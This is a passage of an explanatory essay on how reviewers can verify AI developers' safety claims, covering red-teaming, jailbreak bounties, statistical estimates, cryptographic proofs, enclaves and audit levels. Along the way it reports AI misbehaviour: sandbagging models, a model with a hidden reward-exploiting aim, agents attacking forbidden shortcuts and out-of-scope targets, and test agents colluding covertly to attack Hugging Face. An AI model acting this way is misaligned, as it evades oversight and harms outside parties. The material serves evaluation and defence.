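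Until such tests exist, a reviewer should ask how often the model suspected a test, how the developer looked for suspicions the model didn't write down, and what happened when the developer changed the clues that it was a test. The developer may not know the full answer. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists, among the limitations of its assessment, the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The reviewer can also ask for a comparison between the model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. This can reveal common kinds of misbehavior, but it will probably miss anything the model would do only in rare circumstances.

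## Checking red-team results

Most evaluation scores come from asking every model the same questions. Red-teamers can try whatever they think might work, so they are more likely to find something nobody expected. But when they find nothing, a reviewer has no fixed list of questions to check and has to ask what they tried.

### Found flaws and clean results

A red team that gets past a model's safeguards can hand over the transcript, and a reviewer with access to the same model can try the same input a few times. An invented flaw would soon fail this check. A red team that reports "we found nothing serious" gives the reviewer nothing to try. Repeating the whole search would take a lot of work, and a second clean result might only mean that neither team was good at finding flaws.

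Reproducing a flaw shows that it is real, but people can still disagree about how much it matters, as they did after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a whole class of harmful requests. ITPro quoted Anthropic as saying that outsiders had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws. According to Quartz (2026), the company also cited thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, the UK's AISI and other groups, with the same result. Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

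Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the technique worked but argues that it was minor. The company reports that every other model it tested, including the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. Anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could check this. The earlier finding of "no universal jailbreaks" remained true because this bypass wasn't universal, but anyone who had read it as "no jailbreaks" was wrong within three days. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a separate claim by an outside hacker, which Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak.

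A clean result therefore depends on what the developer counts as serious. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The total sets a minimum rating, which the developer may raise.

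That rule stops a developer from playing down a bad finding after scoring it, but the developer can still score it too leniently in the first place. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0, whatever else it does. A jailbreak's score can also drop to CJS-0 over time as rival models become able to do the same thing. A reviewer should ask for every report the developer received and its score, including those scored CJS-0.

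### What tester counts and hours establish

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers, but that total covers several campaigns on different subjects, and the testers didn't spend all of that time trying to break the model. In one campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defense, intelligence and law enforcement tried to plan violent attacks with GPT-5 and the older o3 side by side. Without knowing which model was which, they rated GPT-5's answers safer in 65% of the comparisons.

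This comparison was sensible, but it shows only that GPT-5 seemed safer than o3, and both could still be dangerous. OpenAI reports a margin of error of just 1.4 points either way, which would normally require about 4,500 independent ratings, or nearly 180 from each person. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

A less prominent passage in the same card is more useful. Two outside groups spent two weeks testing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. They reported 47 findings, of which the card lists 10 as notable. OpenAI changed some safeguards before release and planned further work on other risks. A reviewer can ask for all 47 findings, the reasons 37 were not considered notable, and the fix for each of the other 10. A developer that had done no red-teaming would have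 to invent 47 flaws in a product its own engineers know well.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden behavior without making the model much less capable. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria. The card's account of their work doesn't include the number of testers or the hours they spent. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and the company says it put countermeasures in place.

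The difference may come from access. OpenAI's searches could use the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, while the firms could see only which layer of the safeguards had blocked them. What OpenAI found may also not have met the criteria it set for the firms. Either way, someone who read only about the four firms would have overestimated the safeguards.

OpenAI reports computing time for its automated searches. One measured part of the work on Astra took an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-equivalent chips, or roughly what 1,000 such chips could do in eight days. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 hours. The Astra figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its attackers have become more efficient, so the lower figure doesn't show that OpenAI tested Astra less. One advantage of computing time over a count of testers is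 that it leaves usage records and bills that a reviewer can ask to see.

A careless writer could also easily credit red-teaming hours to the wrong version of a system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a safeguard whose prototype withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38%, and Anthropic reported that it was about as robust on synthetic tests. The human hours are therefore evidence for the prototype's robustness, not the updated version's. Anthropic stated this openly and later ran a bounty on an updated version.

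Knowing when testers found each flaw would be more useful than knowing how many hours they spent in total. If testers found 12 flaws in the first 100 hours of a 300-hour search, five in the next 100 and one in the last 100, they were probably running out of flaws they knew how to find. If they instead found 12, 11 and 12 in the same three periods, they stopped much too early.

### The charge of security theater

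In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature and found little agreement on what red-teaming means or what it should achieve. They thought companies might be using it effectively in private, but argued that presenting it as a solution to every possible risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that appear to protect people but don't. They proposed a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

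Companies have since become more open about the problem. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, acknowledges reasonable doubts about how well current red-teaming works, and describes testing whole products by imitating real attacks. Later that year, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still found the field too narrow. It argues that AI red teams mostly look for technical faults in models, and that red-teaming should question whether a whole plan is sound, as it did in military war games.

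The Astra card addresses some of this criticism. It explains what the firms could see and what counted as a jailbreak, and it covers tests of the model together with its safeguards. But a forger could describe a red-team exercise well and answer a bank of questions just as fluently, so a reviewer needs evidence that the testers can find flaws.

### Planting flaws for testers to find

One way to check whether red-teamers can find flaws is to plant some, much as a positive control checks an automated test. If testers find eight of ten planted flaws, they would probably catch about 80% of real flaws of similar difficulty. If they report no real flaws, that is fairly good evidence that the system has few of that kind. The same report from testers who found only two of the ten would be almost no evidence.

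In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from the automatic scoring systems used in training, even by exploiting those systems' errors. Four teams then looked for worrying behavior and its causes, without knowing the aim or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim using methods such as searching the data, testing the model's behavior and examining its internal workings. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and had no training data, did not discover the aim.

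The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are too few to prove it. If every team had a 75% chance of success regardless of access, the fourth team would still have failed a quarter of the time. Even so, a reviewer should compare outside red teams that can only send questions to a model with the team that failed. The success of the other three teams is no reason to trust such a red team's report that it found no problems.

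*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder exercise. One group of researchers prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests. A second group tried to identify the sandbagging models but couldn't reliably tell them apart from the ordinary ones. Including ordinary models was a good idea because, without them, a team could get a perfect score by calling every model suspicious.

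The same approach works for AI systems that do red-teaming. OpenAI tested whether Astra could rediscover misbehavior that OpenAI's researchers had already found in real experiments, without telling the model what to look for. Six such tasks were part of a wider test of research debugging, and Astra scored 78% on the whole test. A separate score for those six would help a reviewer who has to rely on AI red-teamers.

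A developer could cheat by planting only easy flaws or by telling the testers where to look, so the reviewer or another outsider should choose the flaws and keep them secret until the testers have reported. Testers may also search harder in a special exercise than in routine work, so it is better to plant the flaws during a routine assignment, in a copy of the model that customers will never use.

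### Estimating what two teams missed

If two teams search the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

Suppose team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Team A found 10 of team B's 15 flaws, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the flaws, there are 30 in total, because 20 is two thirds of 30. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so both teams missed about five.

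The estimate is sensitive to the overlap:

| Flaws that both teams found | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated number still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 6 | 29 | 50 | 21 |

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are about equally easy to find. It fails badly if both teams use the same methods. Suppose the system has 60 flaws, but the teams' shared methods can reveal only 30 of them. The teams could find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common, and the estimate would still be 30. The reviewer would expect five more flaws when 35 remained, and an attacker using different methods might find those 35 first.

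If the teams share notes, they will report more flaws in common, which makes the estimate of total flaws too low. If they divide the work, with one testing biology and the other hacking, they will find few or none of the same flaws, and the estimate will be far too high. A reviewer should therefore ask for two teams with different backgrounds and tools, the same assignment, and no contact until both have reported.

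OpenAI could have published an estimate of this kind for GPT-5, since two groups worked on prompt injection. The card lists a combined total of 47 findings but not how many were found by both groups. For Astra, the four firms found nothing that met the criteria, so there is no overlap to count, though their minor findings might overlap. The firms have long worked with OpenAI and know its policies and grading criteria, which probably makes them faster but may also lead them to search in similar ways.

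The number of unfound flaws doesn't measure how serious they are. One universal jailbreak might be unacceptable even if five trivial flaws would be acceptable, so the teams should estimate the number of unfound serious flaws separately if they have found enough serious ones to do so.

### The rule of three

If a model passes every test, testers can estimate an upper limit on how often it fails. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 independent attempts. A tester who sees no failures in 300 attempts can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n attempts without a failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the 520 requests in AdvBench, the limit would be about 0.6%. For a limit of one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without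 a failure.

A 1% limit offers less protection than it seems to, because attackers can keep trying. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule also applies only to attempts of the same kind as those in the test. Three hundred rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. Human attackers learn from each failure, so their next attempt may be unlike any of the previous 300.

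Two results in the Astra card show how much the kind of attack matters. In OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time. That was much lower than the 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but well above the 3% calculated from the internal result.

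OpenAI also gave its models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, since the test used only two planted services. Six days after publishing the card, it expanded its discussion of such limitations. The warning was justified, because Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did in AISI's own simulated exercises. More runs of OpenAI's test would have lowered the statistical upper limit on Astra's attack rate in that test, but they wouldn't have revealed this behavior.

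### Open bounties

A bounty can make a clean result more convincing because the developer no longer chooses everyone who searches for flaws. Its value depends on who can take part. Anthropic's bounty was invitation-only at first, but the company later let outsiders apply to test unreleased safeguards. After the dispute over Fable 5, it opened a program for security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks in the released model.

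The reward also has to be worth the work. An expert who values their time at $100 an hour and expects to spend 500 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, with a 50% chance of success, would need a reward of $100,000 to break even. If better safeguards cut that chance to 5%, the expert would need $1 million. A developer that improves its safeguards but keeps the same reward may therefore get fewer reports partly because the best people have stopped looking.

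A developer could also create a bounty mainly for show, with a small reward, few participants and rules that exclude most flaws. To judge a bounty, a reviewer needs to know how many researchers searched for flaws, what reward they could expect, how many reports they submitted, why the developer rejected any, and whether researchers may publish rejected reports. Permission to publish matters most for catching selective reporting, because it lets researchers make public the flaws that the developer dismissed.

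### Flaws that the developer fixed and retested

A good repair record shows when someone reported each flaw, how the developer reproduced it, what the developer changed, and what happened when someone tried the attack again. Someone could forge this record, but the product's code history should also show the changes, and engineers outside the safety team should remember them.

Anthropic reports that its new safeguard blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests. Customers can notice that side effect, which makes it more believable that the safeguard really changed. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the US government's testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. A reviewer should get that opinion directly from CAISI.

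A developer can block one technique without fixing the underlying weakness. The person who found the flaw should have a chance to get around the repair, and testers should try variations that the developer didn't use to make the repair. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. It collected attacks that AI attackers had developed against earlier models, half of them from an attacker it had not used to produce Astra's training data.

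Astra refused 98.2% of these attacks in the most severe biology category and 91.5% in cybersecurity. The published table combines the results for the familiar and unfamiliar attackers, but a reader can work out the worst case by assuming that every failure came from the unfamiliar one. Astra therefore refused at least 96% of the unfamiliar attacker's biology attacks, which is still reassuring. In cybersecurity the figure could be as low as 83%, so a reviewer should ask OpenAI for each half of the results separately.

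## Proving which model was tested and that the test was run

Suppose a red team reports that a model withstood its attacks, and a week later the developer releases a model under the same name. Nothing in the report shows that the released model is the one the red team tested, or that the published transcripts are complete. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether a company withheld negative findings.

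The model can also change after release. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users can't check which model is answering them. A routing service might secretly substitute another model to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to cut costs, such as using a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely, or skipping some of the model's layers. If a provider does this only occasionally, customers can't detect it from the text alone. Safety results for the advertised model may then not apply to the model some customers get.

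### Fixing a file before the test

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely. To make two versions of a file with the same fingerprint, a developer would need about 2^128 attempts, which would take roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

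A developer can use a fingerprint to commit to a file without showing it to anyone:

1. The developer writes the file and adds a long random number to it.
2. It computes the fingerprint and sends it to the reviewer, but keeps the file secret.
3. It runs the test.
4. It hands over the file, including the random number, and the reviewer checks that the fingerprint matches.

The random number stops people from guessing what a short file says. Without it, if the file said only "the danger threshold is 40%", anyone could compute the fingerprint of that sentence with each whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The reviewer or a public log should record the date, because a developer could backdate its own record.

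| Committed before the test | Change this rules out | How the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Dropping those that the model answered dangerously | Read the file after the test |
| Analysis plan | Moving the danger threshold or choosing a kinder way to score | Read the file after the test |
| Model weights | Releasing a different version from the one committed | Have someone compute the fingerprint of the released weights |

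An analysis plan serves the same purpose here as in a preregistered clinical trial, but it can stay secret until the test is over. The weights are harder to check because developers seldom hand them over. The fingerprint also changes if the developer alters even one weight, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the developer made a small repair or used a completely different model. A developer that changes the model after testing has to explain the mismatch or test again.

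One fingerprint can also cover thousands of transcripts. The developer computes a fingerprint for each transcript, joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. Computer scientists call this a Merkle tree. With 2,048 transcripts, it takes 11 rounds. If the reviewer then asks for transcript 700, the developer supplies it with 11 other fingerprints, and the reviewer uses them to recompute the final fingerprint. The developer can't alter a transcript after learning which ones the reviewer wants, because the final fingerprint would no longer match. And if the developer committed to four attempts at each of 512 questions, the reviewer can tell when a transcript is missing.

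But a commitment shows only that a file existed by a certain date. The developer may have run the test ten times and committed to the transcripts of the best run. If a dangerous model passes a noisy test 30% of the time, it will pass at least once in ten runs about 97% of the time. A developer could also commit to ten different plans and reveal only the one that worked. Numbering the commitments in a public log would show that the other nine plans exist, but it wouldn't show test runs that the developer kept private.

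A better defense is for the reviewer to pick the questions at random after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't prepare for them. Someone must still check that the committed model produces the answers, because a developer can commit to 2,048 invented transcripts as easily as to real ones.

### Hardware that vouches for a test

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

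When the enclave starts, the chip computes fingerprints of the software it loads and signs them in a statement called an attestation. The reviewer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the program that both sides agreed on. The attestation must also include a random number that the reviewer has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. The reviewer sends the test questions only after these checks pass. The fingerprints are most useful if outsiders can build the same program from public code and get the same fingerprints. Otherwise, they show only that some fixed program is running.

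*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI safety tests. In its design, the developer loads an encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the model, code and questions, which is then added to a public log. Customers can later use the model through another enclave, which stops if the model's fingerprint doesn't match the one in the log.

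Their prototype ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), mainly because that type of enclave couldn't use a GPU. The prototype had to use a compressed copy of the model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test. The uncompressed model scored 58.9%, although it also ran with a different context size. The design lets a developer prove that the compressed copy came from the full model, but the 7.5-point gap is a good reason to test the version customers will use.

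Enclaves now slow models down much less than they used to. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, after tuning, protected models run almost as fast as unprotected ones. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe tests by the think tank Pour Demain on a model with about 744 billion parameters. The enclave added 33 to 38% to the running time when auditors recorded the model's internal activity, compared with a typical 5 to 7% without such recording. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave software, so they have an interest in the result.

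### From stand-ins to a commercial model

The first trial between an AI developer and a government tester used almost nothing that needed protecting. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how OpenMined, a nonprofit, worked with Anthropic and UK AISI on the trial in 2024. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets each side submit private files and approve the code before it runs. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret questions. The whole process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

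In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a trial with real secrets on both sides (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own private set. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts. Hiding the prompts also keeps a developer from training its next model on them.

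Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that an enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. But in this trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders also couldn't inspect some of the proprietary code that ran the model. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. A fake would have taken far more skill than Peregrine's forged letters, but part of the evidence still passed through the company being judged. A reviewer could reduce this problem by asking for a different company's cloud and an outside verifier.

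This design also allows selective reporting. Whoever launches the enclave can turn it off, and a developer that launches it and receives the scores could run the test repeatedly and publish only the best score, with a genuine attestation. To prevent this, a public log should record the start of every run before anyone sees a result, and the evaluator should receive the result directly.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that enclaves give limited protection against skilled physical attacks and weren't yet practical for large-scale use of the biggest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Trask and colleagues say their next step is larger clusters. Auditors working at the highest proposed assurance levels would need tools like these.

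### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model, and produces a mathematical proof that those weights gave a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The developer can prove the score for the whole test by proving every answer and either proving the marking or letting outsiders repeat it.

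It may seem odd that someone can check a calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices, and this kind of work has a simple check. Suppose the developer says that multiplying A by B gives C:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The semicolons separate rows. The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and uses them as a column r. Multiplying B by r gives 23 and 31, and multiplying A by that result gives 85 and 193. Multiplying C by r also gives 85 and 193, so C passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 196, and the check would have failed.

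For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the standard method of multiplying A by B takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. If the checker draws from two billion possible numbers, a wrong table has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. The checker sees all the numbers in this simple version, but full proof systems make related random checks on numbers the developer has committed to, and use more randomness to hide those numbers.

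These proofs still take a lot of computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proved a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Across the sizes tested on that model, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running it. At 6.4 cents per run, a test with 500 answers of this length would cost about $32 and take 13 hours, which a large developer could easily afford. Long agent tasks would be harder to prove. UK AISI's hacking tests allow up to 50 million tokens, while the system ran out of GPU memory on a single sequence of about 32,000.

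Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable currently suits open models. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Solberg reports that FlashProve, running a model with about 400 billion parameters on one GPU, handled 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds. By default, each proof confirms only one token of the reply.

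A model can answer a multiple-choice question in one token if it immediately gives a letter. At that speed, 500 such questions would take about 1.3 hours. But a model that can't reason before it answers may score well below its real ability, so this test is the quickest to prove but one of the weakest for showing that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, by a looser standard, but Solberg notes that a truncated reply still passes. In a safety test, a developer could cut off an answer just before it became dangerous. Sable's proofs would expose this because they cover the rule for when the model stops.

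### Whether the proof covers the model customers use

Sable and FlashProve both prove the computation of a copy of the model that uses only whole numbers. Models normally use rounded decimals, and their results can change slightly with the hardware or the order of additions, which makes exact proofs difficult. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the usual version 86.3% of the time. For FlashProve, the two versions differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

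Song objects that the proof therefore covers a model that customers don't use. The objection is fair if the developer tests the copy and sells the original. The developer could avoid this by selling the copy it tested, as Solberg intends, but it would then have to accept any loss of quality. Sable's copies of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

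Song's own system leaves the original model unchanged and checks random samples of its calculations, allowing for small rounding differences. Under the default settings, a provider could still replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without failing the check. This tolerance is reasonable for catching a provider that routes requests to a cheaper model, because almost every calculation would then be wrong. The check works badly for safety evidence, because a developer may need to change only a few words to hide a dangerous answer. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

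*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also saves time by opening only part of the calculation. Its method can commit to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The proof includes some of the model's weights, though, and a developer with a closed model may not want to reveal them.

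Customers wouldn't need a proof with every reply if the provider had to prove any reply they later selected. If a provider used another model for 10% of its replies and couldn't produce a valid proof for any of those, checking 29 replies chosen at random would give a 95% chance of catching it, as with reruns of test records.

### Proofs of how a developer trained a model

Some safety claims are about training, such as "we removed dangerous biology papers from the data" or "we never trained on the test questions". Checking the finished model is a poor way to verify them, because a model can answer a question correctly without having been trained on a particular file.

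Under proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used between saves. A verifier repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks that the new weights are close to the saved ones, allowing some difference because they will rarely match exactly. Proof-of-training-data, from 2023, focuses on whether the developer used the data it declared. One of its checks relies on a model's tendency to do unusually well for a while on data it has just seen. Researchers later found ways to forge proofs under some of the early schemes.

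More recently, researchers have tried to replace these approximate checks with zero-knowledge proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a 512-token challenge takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. At the slowest rate, covering a training run of a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware. A practical proof would therefore have to cover only a sample, and a small sample could easily miss a few forbidden files. At the workshop in May, researchers still described assurance about training as future work.

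For now, a reviewer can ask a developer to commit to its data list and saved weights during training, and to have an outsider record the dates. This wouldn't prove that the list was complete, but the developer couldn't rewrite it after a dispute began.

### A proven score on a weak test

These tools can make it very hard to fabricate test results or substitute a different model. A developer can invent a transcript in minutes, but to fake a sound attestation it would have to break into the enclave, obtain a chip's secret or get help from the manufacturer. Solberg calculates that a false proof in Sable has about a one in 10^31 chance of passing, if the cryptographic assumptions hold and the software has no errors.

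Proving which model was tested and that the test was run doesn't make the test any better. A null result from a careless test is still almost no evidence that a model is harmless. The developer could have committed to the questions in advance, run the released model and reported every attempt, and the model might still have scored low because it refused to answer.

Secrecy can make a weak test harder to notice. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* releases only an overall score, so nobody can tell from it whether the model refused, ran out of tokens or lacked a tool. In Google's trial, AVERI's staff could decrypt and judge the answers, which is much better. A reviewer who agrees to a sealed test should insist that an independent evaluator can read the transcripts and that the same program runs a positive control.

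## Deciding how deep an outside audit must go

A developer can prove beyond reasonable doubt that it ran a test on one model and never mention a second, more dangerous model that its staff use every day. To find the second model, an outsider would have to examine the company's computers, records and staff as well as the evidence it offers. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of outside audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to show how thoroughly the auditor looked. Several of these researchers work for organizations that evaluate or audit AI, so they stand to gain from more auditing, but they are frank about what the cheaper audits would miss.

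### The four assurance levels

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Questions to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
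| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; full safety cases; interviews across the company | Sloppy work; cherry-picked results; rules that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; secret systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; any process or decision | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself |
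| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. An AAL-1 team largely accepts what the company tells it. An AAL-2 team reruns a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the model it examined is the one customers use, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. An AAL-3 team also tracks how the company uses its computing power, to find undisclosed training runs. At AAL-4, which borrows from arms treaty verification, several teams inspect the company independently and even destroy samples of its hardware to look for tampering.

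The lower two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, are a poor defense against faking. Brundage and colleagues write that audits at these levels may find honest mistakes but are "less likely to be able to detect fraud". Even at AAL-2, the auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of careful developers, 40% of careless ones and 85% of those trying to deceive the auditor would pass an AAL-1 audit. A careful developer is then about 2.4 times as likely to pass as a careless one, but only about 1.1 times as likely as a deceptive one. The pass is therefore useful evidence for a reviewer who already trusts the company, but almost useless for one who suspects a fake.

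AAL-3 would catch most deception, although Brundage and colleagues concede that a very skeptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with significant investment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. By their own account, the audits they recommend for now would often miss deception by developers determined to deceive the auditors.

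An audit at any level can also go out of date. A developer might give a model a new tool or relax a filter the week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change.

### The lowest level that would expose each fake

Brundage and colleagues list what each level can detect but don't match the levels to particular fakes. The following matches are inferences from their lists:

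| Fake | Lowest level likely to expose it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Token work that misses an obvious danger | AAL-1 | The auditor runs standard tests |
| Token work that misses a danger only skilled testers would find | AAL-2 | The auditor tests for months with the safeguards removed |
| Selective reporting, with the bad results still on file | AAL-2 | The auditor samples the logs |
| Fabricated score on a repeatable test | AAL-2 | The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests |
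| Testing one model and releasing another | AAL-2 | The auditor compares the two models' statistical patterns |
| Fabricated meetings or approvals that staff agree to confirm | AAL-3 | The auditor reads messages from the time |
| Leaving out a secret model altogether | AAL-3 if it took a large training run, AAL-4 if a small one | The auditor accounts for the company's computing power |
| Fabricated logs from a compromised monitoring system | AAL-4 | The auditor checks the hardware and tamper-evident logs |

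AAL-2 appears often because it is the first level at which the auditor looks beyond the company's summaries. But the auditor checks only a sample, which the company must not choose, and can therefore miss a few invented results among many real ones.

Some fakes, such as an invented trial, don't require an audit, because a letter to the recruiting firm may expose them. Deep audits are most valuable when only people inside the company know the truth.

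### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what deep access can achieve. Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation from one another, found a way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

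About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. An audit of only the company's public products would have missed that model. Six months earlier, Brundage and colleagues had warned about this kind of mistake, which they called "portfolio blindness".

The investigators started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, which could miss less obvious activity. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. To check whether it was complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other reviewers could use this check, because a developer hiding a transcript would also have to remove every trace of it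 from other records. OpenAI supplied both sets of records here, so the check would have been stronger if Hugging Face or another outsider had supplied one of them.

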